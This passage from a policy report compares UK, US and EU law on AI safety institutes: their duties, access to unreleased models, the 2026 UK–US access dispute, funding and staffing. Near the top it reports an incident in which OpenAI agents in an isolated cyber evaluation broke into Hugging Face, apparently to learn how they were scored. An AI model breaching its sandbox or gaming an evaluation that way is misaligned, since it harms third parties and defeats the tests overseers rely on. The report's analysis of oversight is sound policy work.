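> (5) Regulations under subsection (4) need the approval of both Houses of Parliament.
>
> (6) The Secretary of State must review this section every two years and publish the result.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened during one of OpenAI's own cyber evaluations, in which the agents were supposed to be isolated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

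The clause would have covered this attack if the regulations already described systems able to carry out cyberattacks. Ministers had identified that capability in 2023, so they would probably have included it. The phrase "whether or not anyone has released it" is essential because the attack began inside a test, and a clause limited to models on the market would not have covered it. The EU AI Act, for instance, generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. ITIF's proposed amendment in South Korea would have the same weakness, since it concerns models that companies have already deployed.

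In British statutes the singular normally includes the plural, so "a system" can cover 700 agents. The regulations could still miss a danger that comes from hundreds of agents working together if they described only what one agent can do alone.

The answers are less certain under the American texts. The House Science Committee text would require the director to evaluate any system the director considers relevant, as well as security flaws that result from AI systems. Both duties could apply to a model under test, but the text contains no explicit duty to investigate incidents. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the center could assess the agents only from public information or what OpenAI chose to provide. Even the model clause, which would make the investigation the institute's job, would not entitle the institute to OpenAI's records.

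A company that uses an unreleased model to help build its successor is the harder case. The model might design experiments, write training code and check the results before anybody outside the company knows it exists. Subsection (4) covers the model, and if the regulations described an ability to do AI research, subsection (2) would require the institute to assess that ability. But much of the risk comes from how the company uses the model. An assessor would want to know how much of the model's code a person reads, and whether each generation arrives before staff have understood the last. These are facts about the company's working practices rather than a system's capabilities or safeguards, and they can arise without any incident.

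Subsection (3) would allow the institute to study these practices, but a minister who wanted to avoid a dispute with the companies could lawfully steer it away from the subject. The House text has a similar gap. It would require an annual report on new capabilities that systems have or may plausibly acquire, which could include AI research, but it contains no explicit duty to examine how developers use those systems. The Senate bill includes "partially trained" models in its work on voluntary testing standards, so it covers models before release, but only to help develop ways of testing them.

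Adding "and the use of such systems to develop others" to subsection (2) would turn the permission into a duty. The need for those words is visible in 2026, but a drafter in 2023 might well have left them out, so the objection that a statute goes out of date is partly right. Parliament could allow for the next omission by letting ministers add duties to subsection (2) by regulation, but not remove them. Ministers could then respond to a new risk within months, while a successor to Kyle would need an act to drop an old duty. The list would tend to grow, however, and without more staff the institute would have the same problem as a center with 17 functions.

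## Access to models: voluntary agreements and legal powers

An institute with a duty to assess advanced models also needs access to them. Of the institutes compared earlier, only the EU's AI Office is known to have a legal power to demand access, and the others depend on companies agreeing to provide it. In September 2026 Anthropic left the UK institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time, and people in Britain began to debate whether voluntary access was enough.

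### How voluntary access works

A company and an institute usually begin with a general agreement to cooperate. Britain published two such memoranda in 2025, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither is legally binding. The US center has had similar agreements with several developers, including Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April 2024 the AI Security Institute announced that the British and American institutes had also agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

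Some days or weeks before a release, the company opens the model to the testers. They normally use it through the company's servers, much as a customer would, and don't hold a copy. But a company can give testers more access than its customers get. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with both governments' testers in 2025 and gave them "deep system access". OpenAI gave them access to prototypes of safeguards it had not yet put into use, and to versions of a model without its usual refusals. Such versions matter because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has a dangerous skill.

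The company sets the release date, so it also decides how long the testers have to report flaws and check the repairs. In return for access, it gets skilled attackers who work for free and know things about weapons and hacking that its own staff may not. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, each list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found.

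Both sides want secrecy because the company is showing an unreleased product to outsiders and the testers learn working methods for misusing it. The detailed terms are therefore mostly unpublished, and outsiders often cannot tell which companies are cooperating. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the UK institute the same early access that Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The US government has also become more secretive. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a description of the center's testing agreements from its website without explanation, and that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments.

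A company that refuses access breaks no law and faces no penalty. Ministers can complain and MPs can ask questions, but a refusal may not hurt the company's reputation if outsiders don't know which models the institute has received. The institute can still test the model as a customer after its release, but only with the safeguards on and no earlier than everybody else. It can't do even that if the company releases the model only to partners it has chosen, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

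### September and October 2026

Before this dispute, on 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts. He used export controls, the laws that let Washington restrict what leaves the country. The order applied to foreigners wherever they were, and Anthropic cut off all its customers to ensure it complied, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. The government's stated reason was that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, by a method Anthropic called narrow. The models were available again within weeks. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) drew the lesson for Britain that the US government can take a model out of service by order.

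Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave it only to approved American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, confirmed in a letter to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that the institute had not received the model. He added that Anthropic had been clear that nobody outside the United States had it, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported. Anthropic's announcement limited the model to a set of US organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Officials pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release only days earlier.

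Anthropic has not publicly explained why it left the institute out. It said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as soon as possible. Some UK government officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

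On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* notes that Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, both unnamed. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and was meant to secure American systems before partners got the models. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The sourcing is fairly good because it includes officials of both governments, but neither government is known to have published the request or openly acknowledged it.

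It is also unclear which models the institute missed. Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Press accounts linked these launches to the request, but nobody has said on the record whether the institute tested the three models beforehand. The senior US official told Politico that reviewing models before partners saw them had been American policy for "every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless American agencies had already finished with it. The official was describing a policy of the United States testing first, not a permanent ban on testing by partners. A delay could still leave the UK institute with too little time to test, because the period before a release is short.

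Narayan announced on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London, that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models". He said the government had spent weeks talking to the White House and the companies to "retain" access, including at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in Politico's report, and it had already promised the US government early access to Argon, according to Axadle's *Google Restricts Access to New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. A British test of Argon would therefore be possible even if the US government still insisted on testing models first. Narayan is not known to have said whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

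Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access "was restored after 17 days". That is the interval between Politico's report and the Telegraph's 11 October report of a White House U-turn, so the figure probably reflects the timing of the news coverage more than the length of the gap in testing. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to any model other than the one Anthropic model, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* pointed out. Narayan was confident about the new arrangement but told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

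### What the European Union can demand

The powers that the AI Office uses on the European Commission's behalf cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Suppose the office's staff suspect that a model on sale in Europe could help an unskilled person break into hospital networks. They would proceed roughly like this:

1. **Request for information (Article 91).** The Commission demands the developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to check whether the company is meeting its duties. It has to give its legal grounds and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the possible fine. The office may talk to the company informally first.
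2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the office can test the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means a danger serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access through the company's servers or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to run the tests.
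3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can require the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fine (Article 101).** A company that refuses access, gives misleading answers or ignores a required measure risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion the ceiling would be €600 million. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

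These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission made its first binding requests for documents that month. By early December, it was not known to have compelled an evaluation, ordered a company to take measures or imposed a fine. A request for documents is the mildest of these four steps, and a company can comply without giving anyone access to the model. The powers that matter most to testers have therefore not yet been used against a company that refuses.

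They also apply more clearly to released models than to unreleased ones, because the Act generally excludes research and development. However, Commission guidelines treat the duty to manage systemic risk as covering a model's whole life, including training, so the office can argue that it may make requests before a model is released. A company could contest that argument, and its case would be stronger if it had no plans to sell the model in Europe.

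Mythos 5.1 was nearly a test of this. The Commission had held its powers for a month when Anthropic launched the model, yet according to de Zoete no organisation in Europe had it either. The Commission is not known to have demanded access, so the case doesn't show that the power failed, only that having it was not enough. The AI Act is poorly suited to such a case because it lets the Commission take a model off the European market but not make a company bring one there. During the American shutdown in June, before the powers applied, the Commission could only protest that such measures should not discriminate against partners, as Minval Politika reported.

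### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI, two days before two members of Congress published a draft AI bill. FedScoop accurately described the order as asking for early access to models, because a president's order binds federal agencies but can't by itself put a duty on a private company. That takes a new law or an existing one that gives the president the power. The Supreme Court settled this in 1952, after President Truman seized the country's steel mills by executive order to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the power to do so, and he had to return the mills.

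President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, but no known law gives the US center or any other agency a general right to examine a model before its release. A company that ignored the request in the June order would not have broken any law.

It might still have been unwise to ignore it. The government can stop a company from serving foreign customers, as it did about ten days into that same month, and this is a severe threat to a company with worldwide sales. Anthropic got the restrictions lifted after tightening its safeguards and offering Washington expanded early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. American access is therefore formally voluntary, but the government has a legal power it can use to bargain for cooperation. Britain has no comparable power over these companies.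 The American arrangement also leaves companies guessing what will satisfy the officials in charge at the time, which a proper access law would avoid. Transformer describes the June decisions as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers in which the center, which had tested the model, had little influence.

### Would a British power have changed the outcome?

Suppose Parliament had passed an act in 2025 allowing a minister to demand access to any frontier model before its release, with large fines for refusal. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without involving the UK institute, and the minister serves a notice on the company.

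Anthropic could argue that the act did not apply to it, because British courts assume that Parliament legislates only for the United Kingdom unless it makes a wider intention clear. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not use a statutory power to demand documents held abroad by KBR, an American engineering company with no business in Britain. Parliament can avoid this result by stating that the power covers companies and models overseas, as it did for websites in the Online Safety Act 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI also have offices and customers in London, which makes them easier to reach than KBR was.

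Enforcement would be harder. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 under the Online Safety Act for ignoring a request for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. An AI company with British staff, contracts and a reputation to protect would be much less likely to refuse. But if it did, British officials could not go in and get the model themselves, because it would be on servers in the United States.

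The minister would then have to deal with Washington. If the reports are right, the White House made a request in September and did not issue an order. This is the best argument for a British power. If Britain can only make requests too, a company will naturally favour the government that can shut down its exports. A legal power would let the company tell the White House that British law left it no choice, since a US request would not excuse breaking that law.

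The White House could have responded by turning its request into an export control order, as it had done with Fable and Mythos in June. Anthropic would then have faced prosecution in the United States if it obeyed the British notice and a fine in Britain if it didn't, and almost any American company would choose the fine.

A legal power over an American company can quickly become a diplomatic matter, as Britain found with Apple. In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly used its surveillance powers to order Apple to provide a way into encrypted files that customers stored online. Apple instead withdrew its strongest encryption from British customers. American officials objected, and in August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The American government might object less strongly to tests of AI models, because they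 don't involve Americans' privacy as the Apple order did.

A British power would therefore probably not have got the institute access to Mythos 5.1 if the White House was determined to prevent it. It might have been enough if the White House was only mildly interested, or if Anthropic had decided to withhold access for its own reasons. It would also have forced the refusal into the open, since the company would have had to answer a formal notice. It would be more useful against developers that do more of their work in Britain. The clearest example is Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its American parent company is also subject to pressure from Washington.

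An agreement with the United States on model testing could remove the conflict between British and American law, which a British act can't do. A treaty in force since 2022 already does this for data about serious crimes. British police and intelligence agencies can send orders for the data directly to American technology companies, and American law no longer forbids the companies to comply. A testing agreement would also need a British power to issue the orders. The American government would have to want the agreement, however, and in September it apparently wanted to go first. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes for a wider "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. His proposed safeguards include letting independent experts assess how companies manage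 risk, but for now he has only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help.

### Testing as a condition of sale

Parliament could regulate what companies sell in Britain instead of trying to enforce orders about models held overseas. The law could bar companies from offering a frontier model to British customers until the institute had examined it for, say, 30 days. Manufacturers already need approval before they can sell medicines or cars. A company that did not want its model examined could choose not to sell it in Britain.

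The rule would be fairly easy to enforce against the largest developers. Their best models run on their own servers, so they can control who uses them, as Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) explains. The same article recalls that the American attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s failed once the software was freely available worldwide. A sales condition would fail in the same way for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Parliament could stop British cloud companies from hosting an untested model, but it couldn't do much about a copy on a server abroad.

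Had the condition been in force in September, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic wasn't offering that model in Britain. It would have covered Opus 5.5 and the two OpenAI models if the companies wanted to sell them to British customers. The companies could have complied without defying the US government by launching in the United States, waiting for the American review to end, and then giving the UK institute its 30 days. British businesses would then have received the models weeks late, and the institute would have tested them after millions of Americans had started using them.

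Delaying a model's sale in Britain would reduce safety as well as convenience. The delay wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using the model to attack a British hospital, and it might leave the hospital's defenders with an older model than the attacker's. Testing models before they are sold in Britain would still be useful against dangers that arise mainly from use there, such as a model giving bad advice to people in distress, but the institute doesn't concentrate on those.

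A sales condition also gives companies a reason not to release their models in Britain. The British market is much smaller than the American or EU market, and Apple has already withdrawn a feature when the alternative looked worse. Drafters could reduce the burden on companies by letting a model go on sale automatically if the institute missed its deadline, and by accepting tests already done by another trusted government. Accepting those tests would suit the US government, because American reviews would then be recognised in Britain, but the institute would be relying on tests it hadn't seen or designed.

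The government could try a smaller version without an act by announcing that public bodies will buy only models that the institute has examined before release. Few companies would change a worldwide launch for the sake of these contracts, but companies that refused an examination would lose them, whereas refusal currently carries no penalty.

### Should the tester also be the regulator?

Giving the institute a right to see models is a separate decision from letting it block or restrict their release, but British debate often treats them as one. People who oppose both worry that companies would share less. Companies now show the testers half-finished safeguards and answer informal questions about them. Opponents fear that if the testers could fine a company or delay its product, its lawyers would insist on handing over only what the law required. Ministers have attributed the institute's access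 to its standing with developers. One told the House of Lords in June 2026 that developers respect it and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. De Zoete made a similar point in September, crediting "trusted relationships" for the models the institute did receive.

Critics of voluntary agreements argue that goodwill fails when it matters most. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called in July 2026 for a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and step in when a model causes harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It praised the UK institute's technical skill but objected that the institute's findings were not connected to any regulatory action. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what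 we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes making the institute itself the regulator, to enforce a ban on developing superintelligence. The blogger oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, argues that the case for binding rules rested largely on hypothetical abilities in 2024, and that the model Mythos has since made it concrete by finding thousands of unknown security flaws.

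The events of September support each side less than it might claim. Anthropic withheld one of its most capable models, as the critics would have predicted. But if the cause was American pressure rather than a lack of goodwill, a regulator would have met the same obstacle. Meanwhile, OpenAI let the institute test Astra, its most powerful model, though no law required it to. The other side's claim that regulation would make companies secretive is so far a prediction. The EU's AI Office has been both tester and regulator since August, which will eventually provide some evidence, but nobody is known to have compared what companies show it with what they show the UK institute.

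The United States splits aviation safety between the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and airlines, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Congress first placed the board inside the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA, and made it fully independent in 1975. The board can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. It publishes its findings and recommendations, and the transportation secretary has to answer each recommendation within 90 days but may reject it.

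The board can inspect wreckage, demand records and summon witnesses without relying on goodwill, although supporters of a purely voluntary institute sometimes cite this separation in their favour. Manufacturers still cooperate closely with it, partly because they can take part in the technical work of an investigation and partly because the law keeps its official reports out of lawsuits for damages. Its example suggests that companies can tolerate a body with a right to see everything, provided that the body doesn't decide their punishment.

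Congress, however, separated the two agencies so that investigators could criticise the regulator, whose own mistakes might have contributed to a crash. This reason would apply to AI only once there was a regulator whose approvals could be wrong. The comparison is also weaker for tests before release, because a plane crash is public, whereas a company can keep the existence of an unreleased model secret. A right of access to such models would therefore need a duty on companies to tell the institute that the models exist.

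### Who should hold a power of access?

A British act could give the right to demand access to the institute, to an existing regulator or to a minister.

| Holder | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The institute | The people who run the tests decide what access they need | Companies may treat each test as an inspection, and the institute would need lawyers and an appeals process |
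| An existing regulator, such as Ofcom | It already serves notices, imposes fines and defends them in court | It has few people who can test a frontier model, and Parliament wrote its remit for other harms |
| A minister | The institute's staff could use the power on the minister's behalf without becoming a separate body | The minister can choose not to use it when an ally objects |

The drawback of giving the power to a minister would have been decisive in September. The government was then negotiating with the White House and playing down the dispute in public, so a minister would probably have kept a legal notice in reserve, and might have promised not to use it in return for renewed access. This could have been sensible diplomacy, since threatening to issue a notice can achieve more than issuing it. But a power that a minister may leave unused would not satisfy people who want a statute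 so that testing no longer depends on politics.

Ofcom would be harder to dissuade from serving a notice because it answers to its own board. But it would have to borrow the institute's staff to do the testing, much as the European Commission can appoint outside experts. Companies would then know that the institute staff testing their models were working for the regulator. The institute would lose the informal relationship it values with those companies, without gaining any control over when Ofcom used the power.

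Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch is a useful example. It is part of the Department for Transport, but its inspectors have their own legal powers to enter sites, seize evidence and question witnesses. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates the industry. Following this example, Parliament would name the institute's inspectors in an act and give them a right to examine frontier models, with a court to settle disputes. Another authority would decide whether to restrict a model's release.

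The difficult part would be deciding what the inspectors may tell the regulator. If they had to report every flaw, companies would have the same reasons for caution as if the inspectors worked for the regulator. But a ban on all reporting would stop inspectors from telling the regulator that a model had given them instructions for producing anthrax, and only the regulator could stop the release. An act could require inspectors to report serious dangers at once, and bar the regulator from punishing a company for lesser faults that it let the inspectors find and then fixed.

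## Money and staff

An institute with a legal right to examine frontier models would still need money for staff and computers. The UK institute has no statutory basis, yet its budget is six to nine times that of the US center, so an institute can be well funded without a statute. But a statute can change who pays, how long the funding lasts and, in the United States, what the institute is allowed to offer recruits.

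### How Britain pays for its institute

In April 2023 the government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became the UK institute. That November it promised, as a matter of policy rather than law, to keep the institute's yearly funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money.

The institute's funding now depends on three decisions. In a spending review, the Treasury agrees a total with each department for several years ahead. The institute's department divides its total among its units. Parliament then approves the department's money one year at a time.

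The 2025 spending review gave the science department £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, including £240 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The institute gives its budget as £66 million per financial year. At that rate, £240 million would last a little over three and a half years. This roughly fits the four-year research settlement, from 2026–27 to 2029–30, in the department's annual report (DSIT (2026)), though the government does not appear to have published a yearly breakdown for the institute.

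In October 2026 ministers added £120 million to the institute's budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the money without stating a period, and ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) confirmed the sum after the chancellor's speech. Spread over the three years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, it would add £40 million a year and take the annual budget above £100 million. Spent in a single year, it would almost triple that year's budget. Ministers added the money in an ordinary Budget and did not need an act about the institute.

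The institute has no item of its own in the yearly vote for MPs to raise or cut, because the department's totals combine many kinds of spending. A DSIT memorandum to Parliament for 2025–26, for example, put £40.5 million for a set of AI projects under the heading "Modernising and reforming the work of the Government Functions".

### Authorization and appropriation

In the United States, Congress normally makes two decisions about a program's money. An authorization act permits the program and often sets the most that Congress intends to spend on it each year, but it provides no money. An appropriation act lets the agency draw money from the Treasury, usually for one fiscal year starting on 1 October. Different committees write the two, and the appropriators don't have to provide the amounts authorized.

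Congress can appropriate much less money than a statute authorizes. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation for fiscal 2024. Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion, some 40 per cent less, and the foundation had no legal claim to the rest.

The US center has the opposite arrangement, an appropriation without an authorization of its own. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. The House bill to codify the center would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, but the center would still have $10 million until Congress appropriated more. Authorization is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for funding, though it would give the center's supporters a figure to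 cite when they argue with appropriators.

The wording of an appropriation also matters. Congress gave the center "up to" $10 million, according to Roll Call, which doesn't oblige NIST to spend the whole sum there. A minimum would protect the center better. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), a draft spending bill for fiscal 2027, sets one for another Commerce Department agency, which would have to spend "not less than" $16.4 million on enforcing trade rules against China.

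The center is unlikely to get a funding increase soon. Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began, as The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reported. The government is running until 11 December on a continuing resolution, a stopgap act that largely repeats the previous year's funding. The White House had asked for a $993 million cut at NIST, although Congress largely ignored its earlier requests for such cuts, according to FedScoop's *White House sets $75.7B topline IT budget for fiscal 2027*.

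In the meantime, the center has supplemented its appropriation with a two-year, $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund. Transformer puts this year's funding at about $15 million, counting the $10 million appropriation and half of the loan. The loan is a poor substitute for a budget because any repayment would presumably come out of a later year's money. The center's own terms are not public, but MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund's managers have required agencies to repay at least half of new investments since February 2024 and have given priority to full repayment since May 2025. According to the House Science Committee, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, offered an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans when the committee considered the codification bill in June, then withdrew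 it.

### What the figures measure

| Figure | What kind of figure it is | Period |
|---|---|---|
| UK, £100 million | One-off commitment to the taskforce that became the institute | Announced April 2023 |
| UK, £240 million | Multi-year settlement | Set in the 2025 spending review |
| UK, about £66 million | Yearly budget | Each financial year |
| UK, additional £120 million | Budget commitment | Announced October 2026, no period stated |
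| US, up to $10 million | Appropriation | Fiscal 2026 |
| US, $10 million | Loan | Split across two years |
| US, $20 million a year | Proposed authorization in the House bill | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| US, $100 million a year | Proposed authorization in the draft Great American AI Act | Fiscal 2027 to 2029 |

Press accounts of the funding gap between the two countries differ because they use figures from different rows of this table. Transformer writes that the UK institute has almost six times the center's funding. Mint compares £66 million a year with $10 million, a ratio of about nine to one. The Associated Press gives the UK figure as roughly $80 million, which makes the ratio about eight to one. The New York Times report in The Indian Express compares £360 million, about $480 million, with the center's $10 million, and a reader could conclude that the UK institute has 48 times the funding.

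The institute's own figure of £66 million a year explains most of these differences. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million in October, which makes £66 million about $89 million. That is nine times the center's appropriation and six times the $15 million that includes the loan, so Mint and Transformer are both right. The Associated Press may have divided £240 million by four years, which gives £60 million, or $80 million, a year. The £360 million can't be a yearly budget, because it would fund the institute for more than five years at its current rate.

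The ratio of six best describes what the two bodies can spend this year, and the ratio of nine describes what their governments have given them. Neither ratio includes the October increase or the computing the UK institute gets through its priority access to a national programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

### What an act could add to a budget

A British act could make the institute a separate body with its own accounts and its own line in the department's funding request to Parliament. MPs could then see a cut and question ministers about it, but ministers could still make the cut. In the United States, Congress can give the center its own line in the appropriation without writing the center into permanent law, and already does so.

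Multi-year funding doesn't depend on a founding statute either. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the 2025 spending review gave the UK institute its £240 million and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency at least £1 billion. Of the two, only the agency was created by an act of Parliament. American appropriators can also make money available for more than one year. The Senate draft for fiscal 2027 would give the International Trade Administration $590 million and let it spend $102 million of that as late as September 2028.

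Parliament could go further and write a sum into an act, but experience with foreign aid suggests this would be weak protection. A 2015 act required ministers to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on aid, yet the government cut aid to 0.5 per cent in 2021 without repealing the act. If ministers missed the target, they only had to explain why to Parliament, and the courts could not enforce it. A guaranteed sum for an AI safety institute would probably have a similar escape clause, because the Treasury dislikes commitments it can't revise in a bad year.

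### A levy on AI developers

The British government, however, can't impose a levy without an act of Parliament. The Bill of Rights of 1689 bars the Crown from raising money without its consent, so ministers could ask AI companies for contributions but couldn't compel them to pay. American agencies face a further obstacle, since they must normally hand any fees they collect to the Treasury. The Senate draft waives that rule so that the International Trade Administration can keep $12 million in fees, and the US center would need similar permission to keep its own.

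Ofcom, for example, uses a levy under the Online Safety Act to recover the cost of regulating online platforms from the larger companies it regulates. A company generally has to pay if its relevant worldwide revenue is at least £250 million a year, unless it earns less than £10 million of that in the United Kingdom. Ofcom estimates what the work will cost and charges each company a percentage of its revenue. A company must pay the fee even if it objects to an Ofcom investigation.

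A small levy on AI developers could fund the UK institute. If five developers had combined worldwide revenues of £100 billion, a charge of 0.066 per cent would raise £66 million, the institute's whole yearly budget. The institute would no longer compete with laboratories and broadband for the science department's money, and it could offer staff longer contracts because its income would be more predictable.

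Even if a levy on companies funded the institute, ministers would probably keep some control over its budget. Companies pay for most of Ofcom's work, but the government caps its spending. The Treasury would likely insist on a similar cap for an AI safety institute, since otherwise officials could spend what they liked and charge it to companies. The levy would then protect the institute from a shortage of public money, but ministers who wanted it to do less could still lower the cap.

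The objection to a levy is that the institute would depend on the companies it tests. Ofcom faces only a modest risk of this because broadcasters, telecoms companies and postal operators also pay for its work, so losing one company would do little damage. Frontier AI has far fewer developers. If one of the five companies had revenues of £40 billion, it would pay about £26 million, or 40 per cent of the institute's budget. The institute would find it hard to ignore that company's complaints about cost, and the company's departure from the British market would leave a large gap in the budget.

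Setting the charge by a formula fixed in regulations for several years would reduce this dependence, especially if the companies paid the Treasury and the Treasury paid the institute. The charge would also have to apply to every developer above a certain size, whether or not it let the institute test its models. A fee for each test would be a mistake while testing is voluntary, because a company could save money by refusing, and the institute would earn more by running many easy tests than a few hard ones.

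Depending on voluntary help from companies is worse than depending on a well-designed levy, because companies can withdraw the help more easily. HM Treasury announced that Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a separate body that will use AI to detect biological threats, will get up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to twice the £100 million the government is putting in. The credits cost the companies less than their face value, but the lab may come to rely on them, and no known law obliges either company to renew the offer.

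The case for a levy to fund the UK institute is still fairly weak. The institute's budget is small by government standards, and ministers recently chose to raise it. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology trade body techUK, records that techUK had asked for the institute to get more public money. A levy would become more attractive if a future government wanted to cut the institute to save money, or if Parliament made testing compulsory and the institute's costs grew.

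### Pay and recruitment

The UK's AI Security Institute already has special pay arrangements without a statute. Its *Expression of Interest*, a notice for technical researchers, offers total pay of £65,000 to £145,000 and places the role outside the pay framework for the civil service's digital staff. The total consists of an ordinary civil service salary and an allowance, both paid monthly. At the top level, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the salary, so it pays about £21,600 a year into the pension of each researcher at that level. A contribution on the full amount would cost about £42,000.

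According to its careers page, the AI Security Institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, while applicants for other roles must meet the usual civil service nationality rules. This helps explain how an American came to lead the team that extracted the anthrax recipe. Some jobs also need security vetting, and the common levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, so a new arrival may have to wait before doing the most sensitive work.

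An American center would need Congress's help to do the same. Laws and presidential orders limit most permanent federal jobs to citizens, and the ordinary pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House committee that the experts the center needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to attract people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years of public service between better-paid jobs.

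Both the House bill and the draft Great American AI Act would let the center hire "critical technical experts" on better terms. The draft would allow salaries above the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. According to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the House bill would require the government to name a director within three months and allow up to 15 such experts at high executive pay rates. Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number. The Senate bill, as published by the US Congress, would also expand the authority to hire such experts.

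The executive pay scale reaches only about $250,000, so even these hires would earn far less than they could at a leading developer. Several staff at the UK institute gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. Governments can't match such offers, but higher pay makes it possible for people with a mortgage or a family to take the pay cut. Transformer suggests that codification might also attract talent by making the center more stable. That is plausible, although the UK institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff without that security. It offered them early access to models and a direct line to the prime minister's office, which may matter more to applicants than the institute's legal status.

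### What $10 million, $20 million or $100 million would buy

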